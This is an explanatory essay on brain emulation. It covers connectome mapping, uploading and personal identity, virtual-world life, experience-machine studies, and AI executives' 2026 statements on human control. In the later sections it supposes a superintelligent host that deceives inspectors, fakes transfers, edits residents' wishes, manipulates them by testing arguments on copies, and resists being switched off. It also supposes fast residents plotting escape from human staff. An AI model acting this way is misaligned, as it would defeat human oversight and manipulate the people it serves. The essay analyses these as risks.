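Fruit fly maps are a major recent success in brain mapping. In 2024 FlyWire, a project based at Princeton, published a map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In June 2026 another team published a map of a female's brain and nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, this map suggests that local circuits control many of the fly's behaviours, without a single command centre in the brain. People are built differently, but copying only a person's brain might still leave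 out part of what makes them move and feel as they do.

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes the male fly map, which has 166,691 neurons. Seven microscopes took 13 months to image less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre of tissue, and the proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years. Even then, only about 40% of the synaptic connections had a proofread neuron at both ends. A human brain has roughly 500,000 times as many neurons, so proofreading one at the same rate would take about 23 million person-years. A Portuguese-language news report on the male map, *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, describes a human map as far beyond present capacity.

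Better software and microscopes are quickly lowering the cost of mapping neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost $16,500 for the first worm and costs about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion, though human neurons are larger and nobody has yet shown that the methods work on that scale.

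A map of a brain's connections must also be run as a simulation. In a 2024 model of the fly's brain by Philip Shiu and others, every neuron had the same threshold and timing, and the strength of each connection was its number of synapses multiplied by the same constant. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as happens when a real fly finds something sweet. They then tested the model's predictions on living flies. Some were correct and some were not, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian article in Троицкий вариант — Наука.

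That is impressive for such a crude model, but the model is far from an uploaded fly. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head and fed, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model came from the 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body. Other people soon showed fly connectomes apparently playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined some of these demonstrations and reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that one had overtrained on a single song and made little use of its visual input. He points out that a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay.

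Flies may also be a poor guide to people. Mineault explains that fly brains are much alike and their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, add that a connectome shows one brain at one moment, not how its connections change. An emulation that couldn't change its connections might remember its old life but be unable to form lasting new memories.

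To emulate a particular person, researchers would also have to capture what makes her brain different from everyone else's, because a model that was right only about human brains in general would be a different person. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that researchers have only two complete maps of fly brains to compare, so they can't yet say how much fly brains differ.

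Schons thinks today's readers may live to see the first human brain running on a computer, probably in the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar date, but one of its scientists helped write *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, so this is not an independent forecast. According to the report's website, Europe's Human Brain Project had roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade, but several goals it took over from an earlier project proved harder than expected. A superintelligence could speed up the work a great deal, though even Amodei doubts that powerful AI would make uploading possible within its first decade.

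### Whether you would be the one who woke up

The scans that produced these maps destroy the brain. Someone who wanted to move into a computer this way would have to die first and trust that the emulation would be her.

Someone considering life inside a computer might first ask whether her uploaded mind would feel anything. John Searle doubts that a program can understand anything. His doubts don't affect Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, but they matter a great deal to her. If programs can't have experiences either, uploaded people could seem convincingly happy without feeling anything.

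Assuming that emulations do have experiences, a popular argument that people could survive the move into a computer is based on gradual replacement. In this thought experiment, surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain every month with electronics that do exactly the same job.

1. He is still himself after the first month.
2. Each later replacement is as small as the first, so none of them ends his existence.
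3. After a hundred months his whole mind runs on electronics, and he is still the same man.
4. Those electronics could give him a virtual world to live in.

The second step resembles an old puzzle. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap. Perhaps the man fades in the same way, so that no single month is fatal but nobody is left at the end. The philosopher David Chalmers, who discusses gradual uploading in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), argues that the man would go on judging his experiences to be as vivid as ever, because the new parts do the same job as the old ones. If half of those experiences had faded, he would be reasoning normally and yet be badly wrong about his own mind, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. This is a good reason to think that somebody would still be having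 experiences at the end, but a weaker reason to think it would be the same man.

Suppose instead that a scanner reads Maria's brain without harming it. An emulation with all her memories wakes up on a virtual beach, delighted that the procedure worked, while Maria is still sitting in the clinic. They can't both be the woman who walked in, because then they would be the same person as each other, and they are now having different experiences. Maria seems to have the better claim. If the clinic offered to kill her painlessly because her emulation was already in paradise, she would probably refuse. A destructive scan would also leave her dead and the emulation running, but she would die before she could object.

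Whether someone could survive as an emulation depends on what a person is. If people are living animals, an emulation is only a duplicate, and nobody would reach paradise by being scanned. Humanity would then have godlike successors, as in Tegmark's descendants scenario, but humans would not become godlike themselves. If a person is instead a continuing pattern of memories and character, Maria could get there as long as only one version of her existed. Strangely, a technician could then end her existence by running the program twice. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concluded from cases like this that identity isn't what matters. On his view, having a duplicate who remembers your life and carries on your plans is about as good as surviving, so Maria has less reason to fear the clinic than she thinks.

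The same doubt applies to back-ups. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that emulation could allow back-up copies and "digital immortality" if concerns about identity can be resolved. If a copy isn't you, you would still die, even if the back-up spared your family from losing you. The argument from gradual replacement is the most reassuring, but it supports a procedure quite unlike the one that laboratories use on animals.

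Some people might take the risk anyway. Someone with 40 years left might think she has a 10% chance of surviving the scan, after which she would live for 1,000 years. The scan would then give her an average of 100 years. By that measure, it is the better bet if a year in a virtual world is worth more than 40% of a year outside.

### Whether a virtual life would be a real one

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that virtual worlds are real and that people could live good lives in them. He counts a virtual tree as real because it is a pattern of data that exists in a computer, affects other things (a virtual car that hits it will stop), and remains when nobody is thinking about it. On his view, people who discovered that they had been living in a simulation could still believe that trees exist. They would have learned what trees are made of, as they did when physicists told them that solid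 objects are mostly empty space.

This is persuasive for many of the things people care about. A virtual calculator really calculates, and two emulations who meet on a virtual beach can really become friends. Chalmers's virtual worlds are also shared, and people make their own choices in them, unlike in the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine. But a virtual kitten isn't a kitten, and a resident who spent twenty years bringing up a child would have been deceived if the child turned out to have no mind. She might find this hard to check. Sandberg and Bostrom cite research in which people accepted a 20% change in the length of objects they weren't paying attention to, so even an ordinary host could leave out a lot of detail without residents noticing.

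Chalmers's argument also leaves open who controls the data. A virtual house can be real and still disappear when somebody deletes a file. If Chalmers is right, the power of whoever runs the computer is more serious, because residents whose data was deleted would lose real homes and real friends.

### Godlike inside, dependent outside

Engineers already run one computer inside another. Someone who rents a virtual machine from a cloud company can have full administrator rights over it, so she can install or erase anything on it and lock out every other user. But the company's software runs underneath and can freeze or erase the entire machine, and she can't prevent this from inside it.

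A resident of a digital paradise would be in the same position. She could raise mountains, live as a dolphin or remove her own fear of death. Meanwhile the host could:

- **pause** her for a century, which she would experience as no time at all
- **copy** her, question the copy in any way it liked and then erase it, without her ever knowing
- **edit** her memories or wishes, using the same tools that let her change them herself
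- **watch** everything she did, and perhaps everything she thought
- **delete** her, along with her back-ups.

A person living inside a computer could have godlike power over her simulated world and still depend totally on whoever runs the computer. Giving her more power in that world wouldn't reduce her dependence, because nothing she does there changes who controls the machine. Autopotency, the power to change oneself at will, might even make the dependence worse, since a mind that she can easily rewrite is also easy for whoever runs the computer to rewrite.

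Copying would also let a host test arguments on copies of a resident before using one on her, which no campaigner can do today. Suppose the host wants her to sign away her rights, and each argument it can think of has a 1% chance of convincing her. It tries each argument on a fresh copy of her, then erases the copy. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one argument has worked is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The host then uses the argument that worked in a single friendly conversation with the resident, who would remember having made up her own mind.

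If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that people could run a brain on a computer without understanding it, a company run by humans might be able to pause, copy and delete the people living in its computers long before it could read their thoughts or make precise changes to their minds. A superintelligence in control of the computers could probably do all of these things.

People outside computers also depend on things they can't control, and a hostile superintelligence could kill them too. But the host, whoever runs the computer, could confine a critic with a single command, while even a tyrant needs police and prisons. The host could also edit a resident's mind so that, unlike an ordinary prisoner, she didn't know she was confined and might even be sincerely grateful for her freedom.

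### What an hour's delay would mean

Emulations could run much faster than brains if the computers were good enough. A delay outside then becomes a much longer one inside:

time the resident experiences = speed-up × time outside.

For an emulation that runs 1,000 times faster than a human, this gives:

| Delay outside | What the resident experiences |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 17 minutes |
| 1 minute | about 17 hours |
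| 1 hour | about 42 days |
| 1 day | about 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years |

She might lose contact with her daughter, who lives on another computer, and ask the host for help. Even if a human technician restores the connection within an hour, she will have waited 42 days. If the host refuses and she goes to a human court, a ruling that takes one year would reach her after a thousand years of her time. If the host instead pauses her for the hour, she won't experience the wait, but friends who run at her speed will have lived 42 days without her.

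Residents could also use their speed against human hosts. If the staff need an hour to notice that residents are planning to escape, the residents have had 42 days of their own time to plan. They would be like Vinge's fast-thinking captive. They would not have this advantage over a superintelligent host, which could think as fast as they do and would also decide how fast they ran.

### A host that grants every wish, and one that wants work

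In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he published online in 2002, people come to live inside a well-meaning supercomputer. Its maker, Lawrence, has given Prime Intellect rules against harming people or letting them come to harm. It discovers how to control matter, cures everyone and rebuilds the universe inside itself, so that people can have any world they want. It also won't let anybody die for good. Caroline, an old woman it saved from a fatal illness, comes to hate her new life and spends it on violent games in which she dies and the machine brings her back.

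Caroline has nearly every power on the list of what people might do at technological maturity, but she can't refuse the arrangement. Lawrence built the machine, but he can't simply switch it off. They finally end its rule by arguing with it, so even their escape depends on how it responds. Williams's novel is fiction, so it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would behave this way. It does show how a rule that sounds kind, such as never letting anyone come to harm, could leave people unable to escape a machine that grants them unlimited wishes.

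Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future in which companies run emulated people, or "ems", for their labor, not to grant their wishes. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before any other kind of AI can replace human workers, and he uses ordinary economics to work out what would follow. Companies would copy the few hundred most productive people many times. If an emulated accountant's work is worth $50 an hour and she costs $2 an hour to run, companies can profit by copying her until there are so many accountants that the next one's work is worth barely $2 an hour. Wages would fall to about the cost of the hardware, and most ems would work for most of their waking lives.

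Some ems would exist for only a few hours, to do one task, and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson thinks many wouldn't mind, partly because employers would copy the people who were happiest to live like this. Even ems too poor to take an afternoon off could have beautiful virtual surroundings, because scenery costs much less to simulate than minds.

Hanson's ems, or emulated human minds, have some bargaining power because employers need them. After a singularity they would probably lose it, since a superintelligence could do their work better and more cheaply. It would have little reason to overwork them, but also little reason to keep them running unless it cared about them.

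### What could protect residents

A resident's most obvious protection would be to own the computer she lives in and pay people she trusts to guard it. This would protect her reasonably well from a cloud company. It would protect her from a superintelligence only if the superintelligence chose to respect her property, since it could break into the computer or cut off the power.

She could also spread herself over several hosts, but that makes some dangers worse. Suppose that five independent hosts each hold a complete copy of her, and each has a 10% chance of turning against her. The chance that all five do so and delete her is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, but the chance that at least one makes its own copy and mistreats it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. She could reduce that second danger by dividing her data so that no single host had enough to run her. However, a superintelligence that could break into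 one host could probably break into the rest, so the hosts would no longer be independent.

Encryption might protect her better. Computer scientists have ways of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. A host that ran an emulation this way couldn't read her thoughts or make precise edits to her mind, though it could still pause or delete her. If the mathematics is sound, greater intelligence may not be enough to break the encryption. But present methods are typically thousands of times slower than ordinary computing. A 10,000-fold slowdown would reduce an emulation from 1,000 times human speed to a tenth of human speed. Somebody outside would also have to hold the key, and whoever scanned her brain would have seen the data before anyone encrypted it.

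The law could treat emulations as persons, so that deleting one without consent would be killing and editing one would be assault. That would deter human companies, because courts can reach their owners, offices and bank accounts. The courts would need judges who run as fast as the emulations, or cases would take centuries of the emulations' time. They would also have to tell emulations from imitations like the diary program, perhaps by inspecting how the software works, since conversation might not settle it. Like other rights, legal personhood would not protect emulations from a superintelligence with the final say, because nobody could enforce a judgment against it.

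Personhood would also need limits on copying. In a virtual town of 10,000 voters, a host could make 10,001 copies of one loyal resident and win every election. Hanson's accountants would be better paid if employers couldn't copy them without limit. A law might let each person run only one copy at a time and require back-ups to stay switched off. Inspectors could enforce this against a company by counting its computers and measuring how much power they used. But a superintelligent host could copy people on machines the inspectors didn't know about, or deceive them about what was running on the machines they inspected.

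A right to leave seems the most valuable of these protections, because hosts that had to compete for residents would have a reason to treat them well. To leave, residents would need their minds stored in a standard format that any host could run, and either another host willing to take them or a robot body. But leaving would mean sending a copy and deleting the original. If the old host secretly kept the original, one version of the resident would wake up free and the other would find that nothing had happened, like Maria in the clinic.

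A superintelligent host could also fake an uploaded person's move to another host. It could show her a journey, a new host and a contract with better terms while keeping her on the same machine. If she asked for a robot body and a walk in a real wood, it could simulate both. She couldn't tell by looking, because everything she saw would come through the host.

People who hadn't moved in could find out what was happening inside by visiting the building and checking the machines, and could perhaps intervene. If they controlled the power supply, they could threaten to switch the host off, though that would stop the residents too. They might still lose to a superintelligence that was ready to resist them. If everyone accepted the offer to move in, nobody would be left outside to check or intervene.

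## Whether people would want such a life

People might turn down a digital paradise even if the host were honest and they could leave whenever they liked. They could have anything they asked for, but nobody would need them to do anything. Some philosophers think that is a good reason to refuse. Others suspect that people would refuse mostly because they fear change. Experiments give both sides some support.

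### The purpose problem

People do most things because something needs doing. They work to pay the rent and brush their teeth so as not to lose them. In his Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom compared these needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. He wondered whether people without them would become "contented pleasure blobs". This is the *purpose problem*, which goes roughly like this:

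1. People do most things for the sake of some result.
2. After a singularity, machines could get nearly all of those results better than people could.
3. So people's own efforts would add almost nothing.
4. Anyone who felt bored or useless could use autopotency to stop feeling that way, so even boredom would be no reason to get up and do something.
5. So most of people's present reasons for acting would disappear.

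Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid work, but people still have good reasons to do things in their free time. In *deep redundancy*, those reasons mostly disappear too.

| Activity | Shallow redundancy | Deep redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Nobody will pay you, but you can still help your neighbours | Your neighbours get better help from machines |
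| Exercise | You have more time for the gym | Tiny robots keep you fit while you sleep |
| Learning | You have more time to study | An AI edits the knowledge into your brain |
| Parenting | You have more time with your children | An AI would bring them up better |

Bostrom doesn't find shallow redundancy very worrying. He recommends a culture that teaches people to enjoy hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation. But people haven't shown much appetite for leisure so far. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would become four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps 25% less, and that they have spent most of the gains on consumption, partly to outdo one another. After a singularity, people would have leisure whether they wanted it or not, because nobody would hire them.

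A few jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. In Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom suggests priests, politicians and prostitutes. Chace points out that even jobs like these might disappear if machines became conscious.

Parenting is the hardest example to accept. The Independent quotes Bostrom's warning that you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". But he told Bi that even a perfect robot substitute would lack something, because parent and child value their connection and not just the services they provide. This is a good reason for parents to stay in their children's lives, but it can't give a very long life its purpose, since someone who lives for 1,000 years and spends 20 raising children has another 980 to fill.

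### Bostrom's answers and their critics

Bostrom answers the purpose problem by starting with an empty life and adding good things to it. He begins with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily and which might be the most important of them. He then adds rich experience, so that people take pleasure in something, such as beauty or understanding a deep truth. He also thinks that ending suffering might be reason enough to want such a world, whatever else it contained.

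Chace's review describes how autopotency could abolish the feeling of boredom without making anybody's life more interesting. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man called Peer has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs. He has carved hundreds of thousands of them and is never bored, even though his life is extremely boring.

Bostrom's best reply is that not everything has to be interesting. Astral Codex Ten quotes his remark that the 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier. That seems right about tea, and Peer's life is disturbing mostly because he cares only about chair legs. Someone who also had friends, music and a garden would be much easier to envy.

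The next addition is *artificial purpose*, which people get by setting themselves a goal and ruling out the shortcuts. Golfers already do this, because carrying the ball to the hole wouldn't be playing golf. People could also agree to climb a mountain without help from the machines.

Alexander, who wrote that review, doubts that sport would survive. If scientists could read a weightlifter's potential from her genes and knew the perfect training programme, a computer could predict what she would lift in two years. If athletes had artificial bodies, the richest would buy the best ones, and the real contest would be about the rules.

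This is a serious problem for weightlifting but a smaller one for games that depend on what an opponent chooses to do. Chess is an encouraging example. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and a cheap phone can now beat anyone, yet millions of people still play. No one needs human players to find good moves anymore, and the players don't seem to mind. They would have a harder time if anyone could become a grandmaster by editing her brain, but they could agree not to, as they now agree not to consult their phones during games.

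Some people would still feel they were only playing. For them, Bostrom looks to purposes that other people provide. Suppose Anna wants Ben to climb a mountain by himself, and Ben cares about what Anna wants. Ben then has a real reason to climb it, and no machine can do it for him. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and he is right if Anna adopts the wish only to keep Ben busy, because Ben would know she could drop it whenever she liked.

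The idea is more convincing when Anna would have had the wish anyway. If she is getting married, she wants her brother to give a speech he wrote himself, and a better one from an AI would disappoint her. The third step of the purpose problem fails here, because the result she wants includes her brother having written the speech. Bostrom thinks many traditions work like this. People can't send robots to fast for them or to honour a grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her. He also suspects that urgent needs keep people from noticing many subtler reasons for acting.

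Alexander replies that religion might not survive either. People with vastly greater intelligence might work out which religion is true, if any, and worship would then be a routine obligation. He is more hopeful about politics, since people would still have to settle questions such as whether to allow dangerous zones where nobody can be rescued. But a parliament would be closer to a pastime if a superintelligence had the final say, so politics would leave people with at least one important job only if they kept final control.

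Some philosophers think a life needs more than purposes like these. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world, which deeply redundant people couldn't do. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. In his review of Bostrom's book, Matthew Hammerton objects that this shows only that one plausible theory allows for meaningful lives in utopia. Bostrom doesn't defend that theory systematically against its rivals. He also doesn't explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning, and without that nobody can tell whether the exchange would be a good one.

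Robin Hanson makes a different complaint in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias. He argues that Bostrom asks what people like himself, left-leaning academics in rich Western countries, would enjoy. Many earlier people would have wanted honour, victory over their enemies or countless descendants. Hanson expects the values of future beings to be at least as unfamiliar. If he is right, today's readers can judge such a life only for themselves, not for the people who would live it.

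### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank and feel exactly as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They could choose two years of experiences at a time, and while inside they wouldn't know that none of it was happening. In a 1989 version, they would choose all the experiences for the rest of their lives at once.

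Nozick thought most people would refuse and suggested three reasons. They want to *do* certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to *be* a certain kind of person, and someone who floats in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want *contact with reality*, but the machine limits them to a world no deeper than what people can construct.

Philosophers have mostly used this as an argument against *mental state theories* of well-being, which hold that only how life feels from the inside can make it good or bad for the person living it. If those theories were true, people would seem to be making a mistake by refusing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that the argument works best as an inference from the fact that many people care about reality for its own sake. The best explanation of that fact may be that reality is good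 for them.

In the shared virtual worlds that Chalmers defends, people really do things with and for one another, so the worry that they would only seem to do things mostly disappears, though it remains for some achievements. Maria can write a real novel there, but if she "discovers" a medicine that the host hid for her to find, she has only solved a puzzle.

The worry about being someone doesn't apply either, provided residents make their own choices. Maria can be generous or cowardly in a virtual world because other people gain or suffer from what she does. Autopotency raises a different doubt. Nozick anticipated it when he imagined a *transformation machine* that could make you any sort of person you liked. If Maria became patient by pressing a button, she would really be patient, but she might deserve less credit for it.

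A shared world answers the worry about contact with reality less completely than it answers the others. The other residents are real, and Maria needn't have any false beliefs about where she is, but someone would still have made everything around them. A superintelligence could make a far deeper world than people could, with natural laws that took centuries to work out, but residents would still be studying what the superintelligence had designed. Someone who wants to know how the universe works would have to study the world outside.

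### What happens when researchers reverse the question

Nozick's argument assumes that people refuse the experience machine because they value reality. But they might just prefer the life they already have. Psychologists call this preference *status quo bias* when it is unreasonable.

To separate the two explanations, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) turned the question round. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in an experience machine, and to decide whether to unplug. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, describes three versions, each of which went to 24 students. They differed in the real life that was waiting:

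- a prisoner in a maximum-security prison
- a multimillionaire artist in Monaco
- no description at all.

Only 3 of the 24 chose reality when it meant prison, while about half chose it in each of the other two versions. If people cared only about reality, nearly all of them would have unplugged. If they cared only about pleasure, many more would have left for Monaco than for a life they knew nothing about. Attachment to the life they already had would explain why so many stayed.

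The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% result from the prison version as evidence of status quo bias, without mentioning the prison. It is weak evidence, because almost anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The other two versions are better evidence, but the groups were tiny. If 12 of 24 people choose something, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

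Dan Weijers reports a larger study in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students in four classes one of seven versions of the question. In Nozick's original version, 66 of 79 students chose reality. Weijers then removed distracting details, asked about a stranger called Boris instead of the students themselves, and finally specified that Boris had already spent half his life in the machine, so that neither choice was the status quo.

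| Version | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 16% |
| For yourself, with fewer distractions | about 32% |
| For a stranger | about 44% |
| For a stranger who has spent half his life in the machine | about 55% |

Together the changes added about 40 percentage points, but removing the status quo accounts for only about 12 of them. Asking about a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, since people are less attached to someone else's life, but it may just as well make them care less about what the stranger would miss. Weijers concludes that his fairest version provides no strong evidence for or against mental state theories.

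The students' explanations suggest that many of them were answering a different question from Nozick's. About a third of those who refused the machine in his version ignored its rules, for example by worrying that it might break down. In a 2018 study by the philosopher Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality showed similar failures of imagination, compared with 39% of other people. Nozick asked readers to set such concerns aside, but people deciding whether to enter a real digital paradise would have good reason to worry about breakdowns and about who controls it.

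### Whether people are attached to their lives or to one another

Basil Smith, another philosopher, thinks De Brigard's students may have been reasonable, because unplugging would have meant losing everyone they knew. He surveyed a more varied group of people in two countries, and 71% chose to stay in the machine when leaving meant starting again, compared with 59% in a similar version of De Brigard's survey. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) summarizes Smith's view as being that people are holding on to people and places they value, rather than irrationally clinging to the status quo.

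Weijers tested this with American adults he recruited online, using attention checks to remove careless answers. The machine in his question contained enhanced copies of the user's friends and family but no other real people. He asked "what is the best thing for you to do for yourself". Of 140 participants, 42% said they should accept. He told a separate group of 101 that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never be in contact again, and 68% of that group said they should accept.

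So much of what these participants valued about reality seems to be contact with real people. A third of them still preferred to stay outside, even with everyone else gone. Neither version tested a shared world, where the friends inside would be real. If losing people is the main objection to a solitary machine, a shared paradise should be more popular, at least once people's friends had begun to move in. Each person who moved would give the others another reason to follow, and the last few might go mainly to avoid being alone.

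The machine itself may also put people off. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29% of participants would accept the machine, while 53% would accept a pill that gives pleasant experiences. The pill leaves people in the real world among real people, so the difference could come from dislike of machinery, attachment to reality, or both.

People seem to prefer reality when they don't have to give up any pleasure for it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked about two equally pleasant lives, and more than 90% of participants chose the real one for a stranger. Participants could not answer that the lives were equally good, which probably raised the figure. Even someone who thinks reality almost certainly doesn't matter should choose it in a tie, in case it does. The result therefore suggests that people give reality some weight,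 but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds the example of Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. This supports the idea that a shared virtual life can be worthwhile. But users can log out, and they still eat, sleep and grow old in the ordinary world, so joining Second Life is a much smaller commitment than accepting the life a superintelligence might offer.

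### What the public says about superintelligence

These studies don't show whether people would accept a paradise ruled by a superintelligence, because the experience machine has no ruler. When *Life 3.0* came out in 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization that Tegmark co-founded, invited visitors to its website to choose among his scenarios. The respondents were self-selected, and many had presumably come because of the book.

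A survey like this can be badly wrong even if it is very large. If 30% of the public preferred the libertarian utopia, and these people were five times as likely as anyone else to fill in the survey, they would make up 68% of the respondents. A million more answers wouldn't correct this if they came from the same groups in the same proportions.

The institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults is a better guide to public opinion. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is provably safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, and 73% wanted strong regulation. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence and chose the questions, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

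The 64% figure includes both people who would welcome a superintelligence once it was safe and people who wouldn't want one on any terms. "Controllable" also leaves open who would be in control. Someone who mostly fears dictators might find a superintelligence that obeys its owner more frightening than one that doesn't.

People may also oppose building a superintelligence without disliking the life it might provide. A woman might vote against building one because it could kill her children, and still choose a comfortable life under Tegmark's benevolent dictator if it already existed. Another might love the idea of a digital paradise but refuse to let any machine have the final say. A useful poll would describe the standard of living and the form of government separately, then ask people to rate every combination.

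### When a system can change what people want

Bostrom thinks people who look down on pure pleasure might easily change their minds if they tried it. They probably would, but people who try heroin often want more of it too. Trying something can teach a person what it is like or change what she wants, and it is hard for an observer to tell which has happened.

A superintelligence could make such changes deliberately, which would make residents' satisfaction nearly worthless as evidence that their world is good. Suppose 95% of residents are content in a good virtual world. A worse world makes 40% of its residents miserable, but its host edits the minds of 95% of the miserable ones. That leaves 98% of its residents content, so the worse world does better in a survey. Persuasion alone could have a similar effect on a survey or on a referendum on AI rule.

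On a mental state theory, the edited residents might be well off, since they feel as good as anyone else. That view is coherent, but it means their approval isn't a separate reason to think the world is a good one.

Preferences from before a superintelligence aren't perfectly reliable either, because people know little about the life on offer and may be too attached to their own. They also get their wishes partly from parents, advertisers and friends. An uncorrupted preference therefore can't be one that nobody has influenced. A more realistic standard is that a person's preference for her life counts as good evidence if:

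- she would have felt differently had the life been worse
- she would keep the preference after learning exactly how she came to have it
- nobody changed her wishes without her informed agreement
- she could act on the opposite preference, by leaving.

The edited residents fail the first test, because they would be content with almost anything. A woman who came to love opera because a friend took her every month passes all four.

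Requiring informed agreement protects people less than it seems to. Peer could have come to love making chair legs in small steps, first asking to enjoy woodwork a little more, then to mind repetition a little less, and agreeing happily each time. A law could prevent this by requiring his original self to approve of the end result, but it would also rule out many good changes. For example, a ten-year-old who hates poetry might be horrified to learn that she will one day teach it.

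People could learn more from a trial. Researchers would choose half of a large group of volunteers by lottery to spend a year in a virtual world, with a ban on editing their wishes. Everyone would then spend a year outside before deciding where to live. The lottery would make the two halves comparable, and the year outside would give the returning volunteers time to become attached to ordinary life again. If most of them still wanted to go back, that would be much better evidence about whether people would want such a life than a philosopher's refusal to enter or a resident's delight at living there.

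The volunteers would need something like implants, because a scan that destroys the brain leaves nobody to return. Someone other than the host would have to check that the host hadn't tampered with the volunteers' wishes. A superintelligence that ran the trial could change the volunteers and then deceive the inspectors, so people would have to hold the trial while they still controlled the computers.

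## Proposals for keeping both abundance and self-government

Writers have suggested several ways to get a superintelligence's medicines and wealth without being ruled by it. People could spread power among many competing AI systems, bind those systems to human law, lend them authority that voters can take back, or guarantee people a place to live outside their rule. Other writers would avoid the choice between abundance and self-government by not building a superintelligence. Most of these ideas would work well enough with AI systems weaker than the people overseeing them. A superintelligence would be far stronger, so supporters of each arrangement have to explain why a superintelligence would keep to it when it could break it.

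### What the AI companies said about handover

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that people should stay in control. Early in the month, Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all say over the future is "a terrible sales pitch", according to the AFP article *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* in The Straits Times. On November 22, Wang rejected handing over control and called for technology that gives everyone more agency. He thought this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or stop, and hadn't described an alternative.

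Three days later, Axios reported that executives were pushing back against the idea that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, a view it called common inside Anthropic. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the critics had not named Anthropic in public. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, a summary of the report, makes the stronger claim that some employees associated with Amodei agree that humans will, and should, safely hand over authority. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has consistently argued for human oversight and that the company trains Claude to preserve it.

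Axios also described an Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit. According to the newsletter Obsolete, co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote it. On it he asked what the company's vision of a better world was for the next 5, 10 or 15 years, and added "utopia ruled by god in a box" in brackets. Because the phrase is an aside in the middle of a question, it could be an aim, a joke or a description of what other people imagined. It also doesn't specify who would control the box. Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full company approval.

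Amodei replied on X that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that people should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security, and that the old argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also distinguished governing from doing tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces the post at length.

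CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei wants governments, companies, individuals and society to share decisions about how much autonomy AI should have. He also accused rivals of talking about human control while releasing much the same automation as everyone else.

AFP compared the denial with two of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he had said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and give orders to humans. The February remark fits his distinction if he meant tasks such as surgery. The 2024 remark was a prediction, so it doesn't show that he wants AI to lead. But people who take orders from an AI all day might not see much difference between automation and government.

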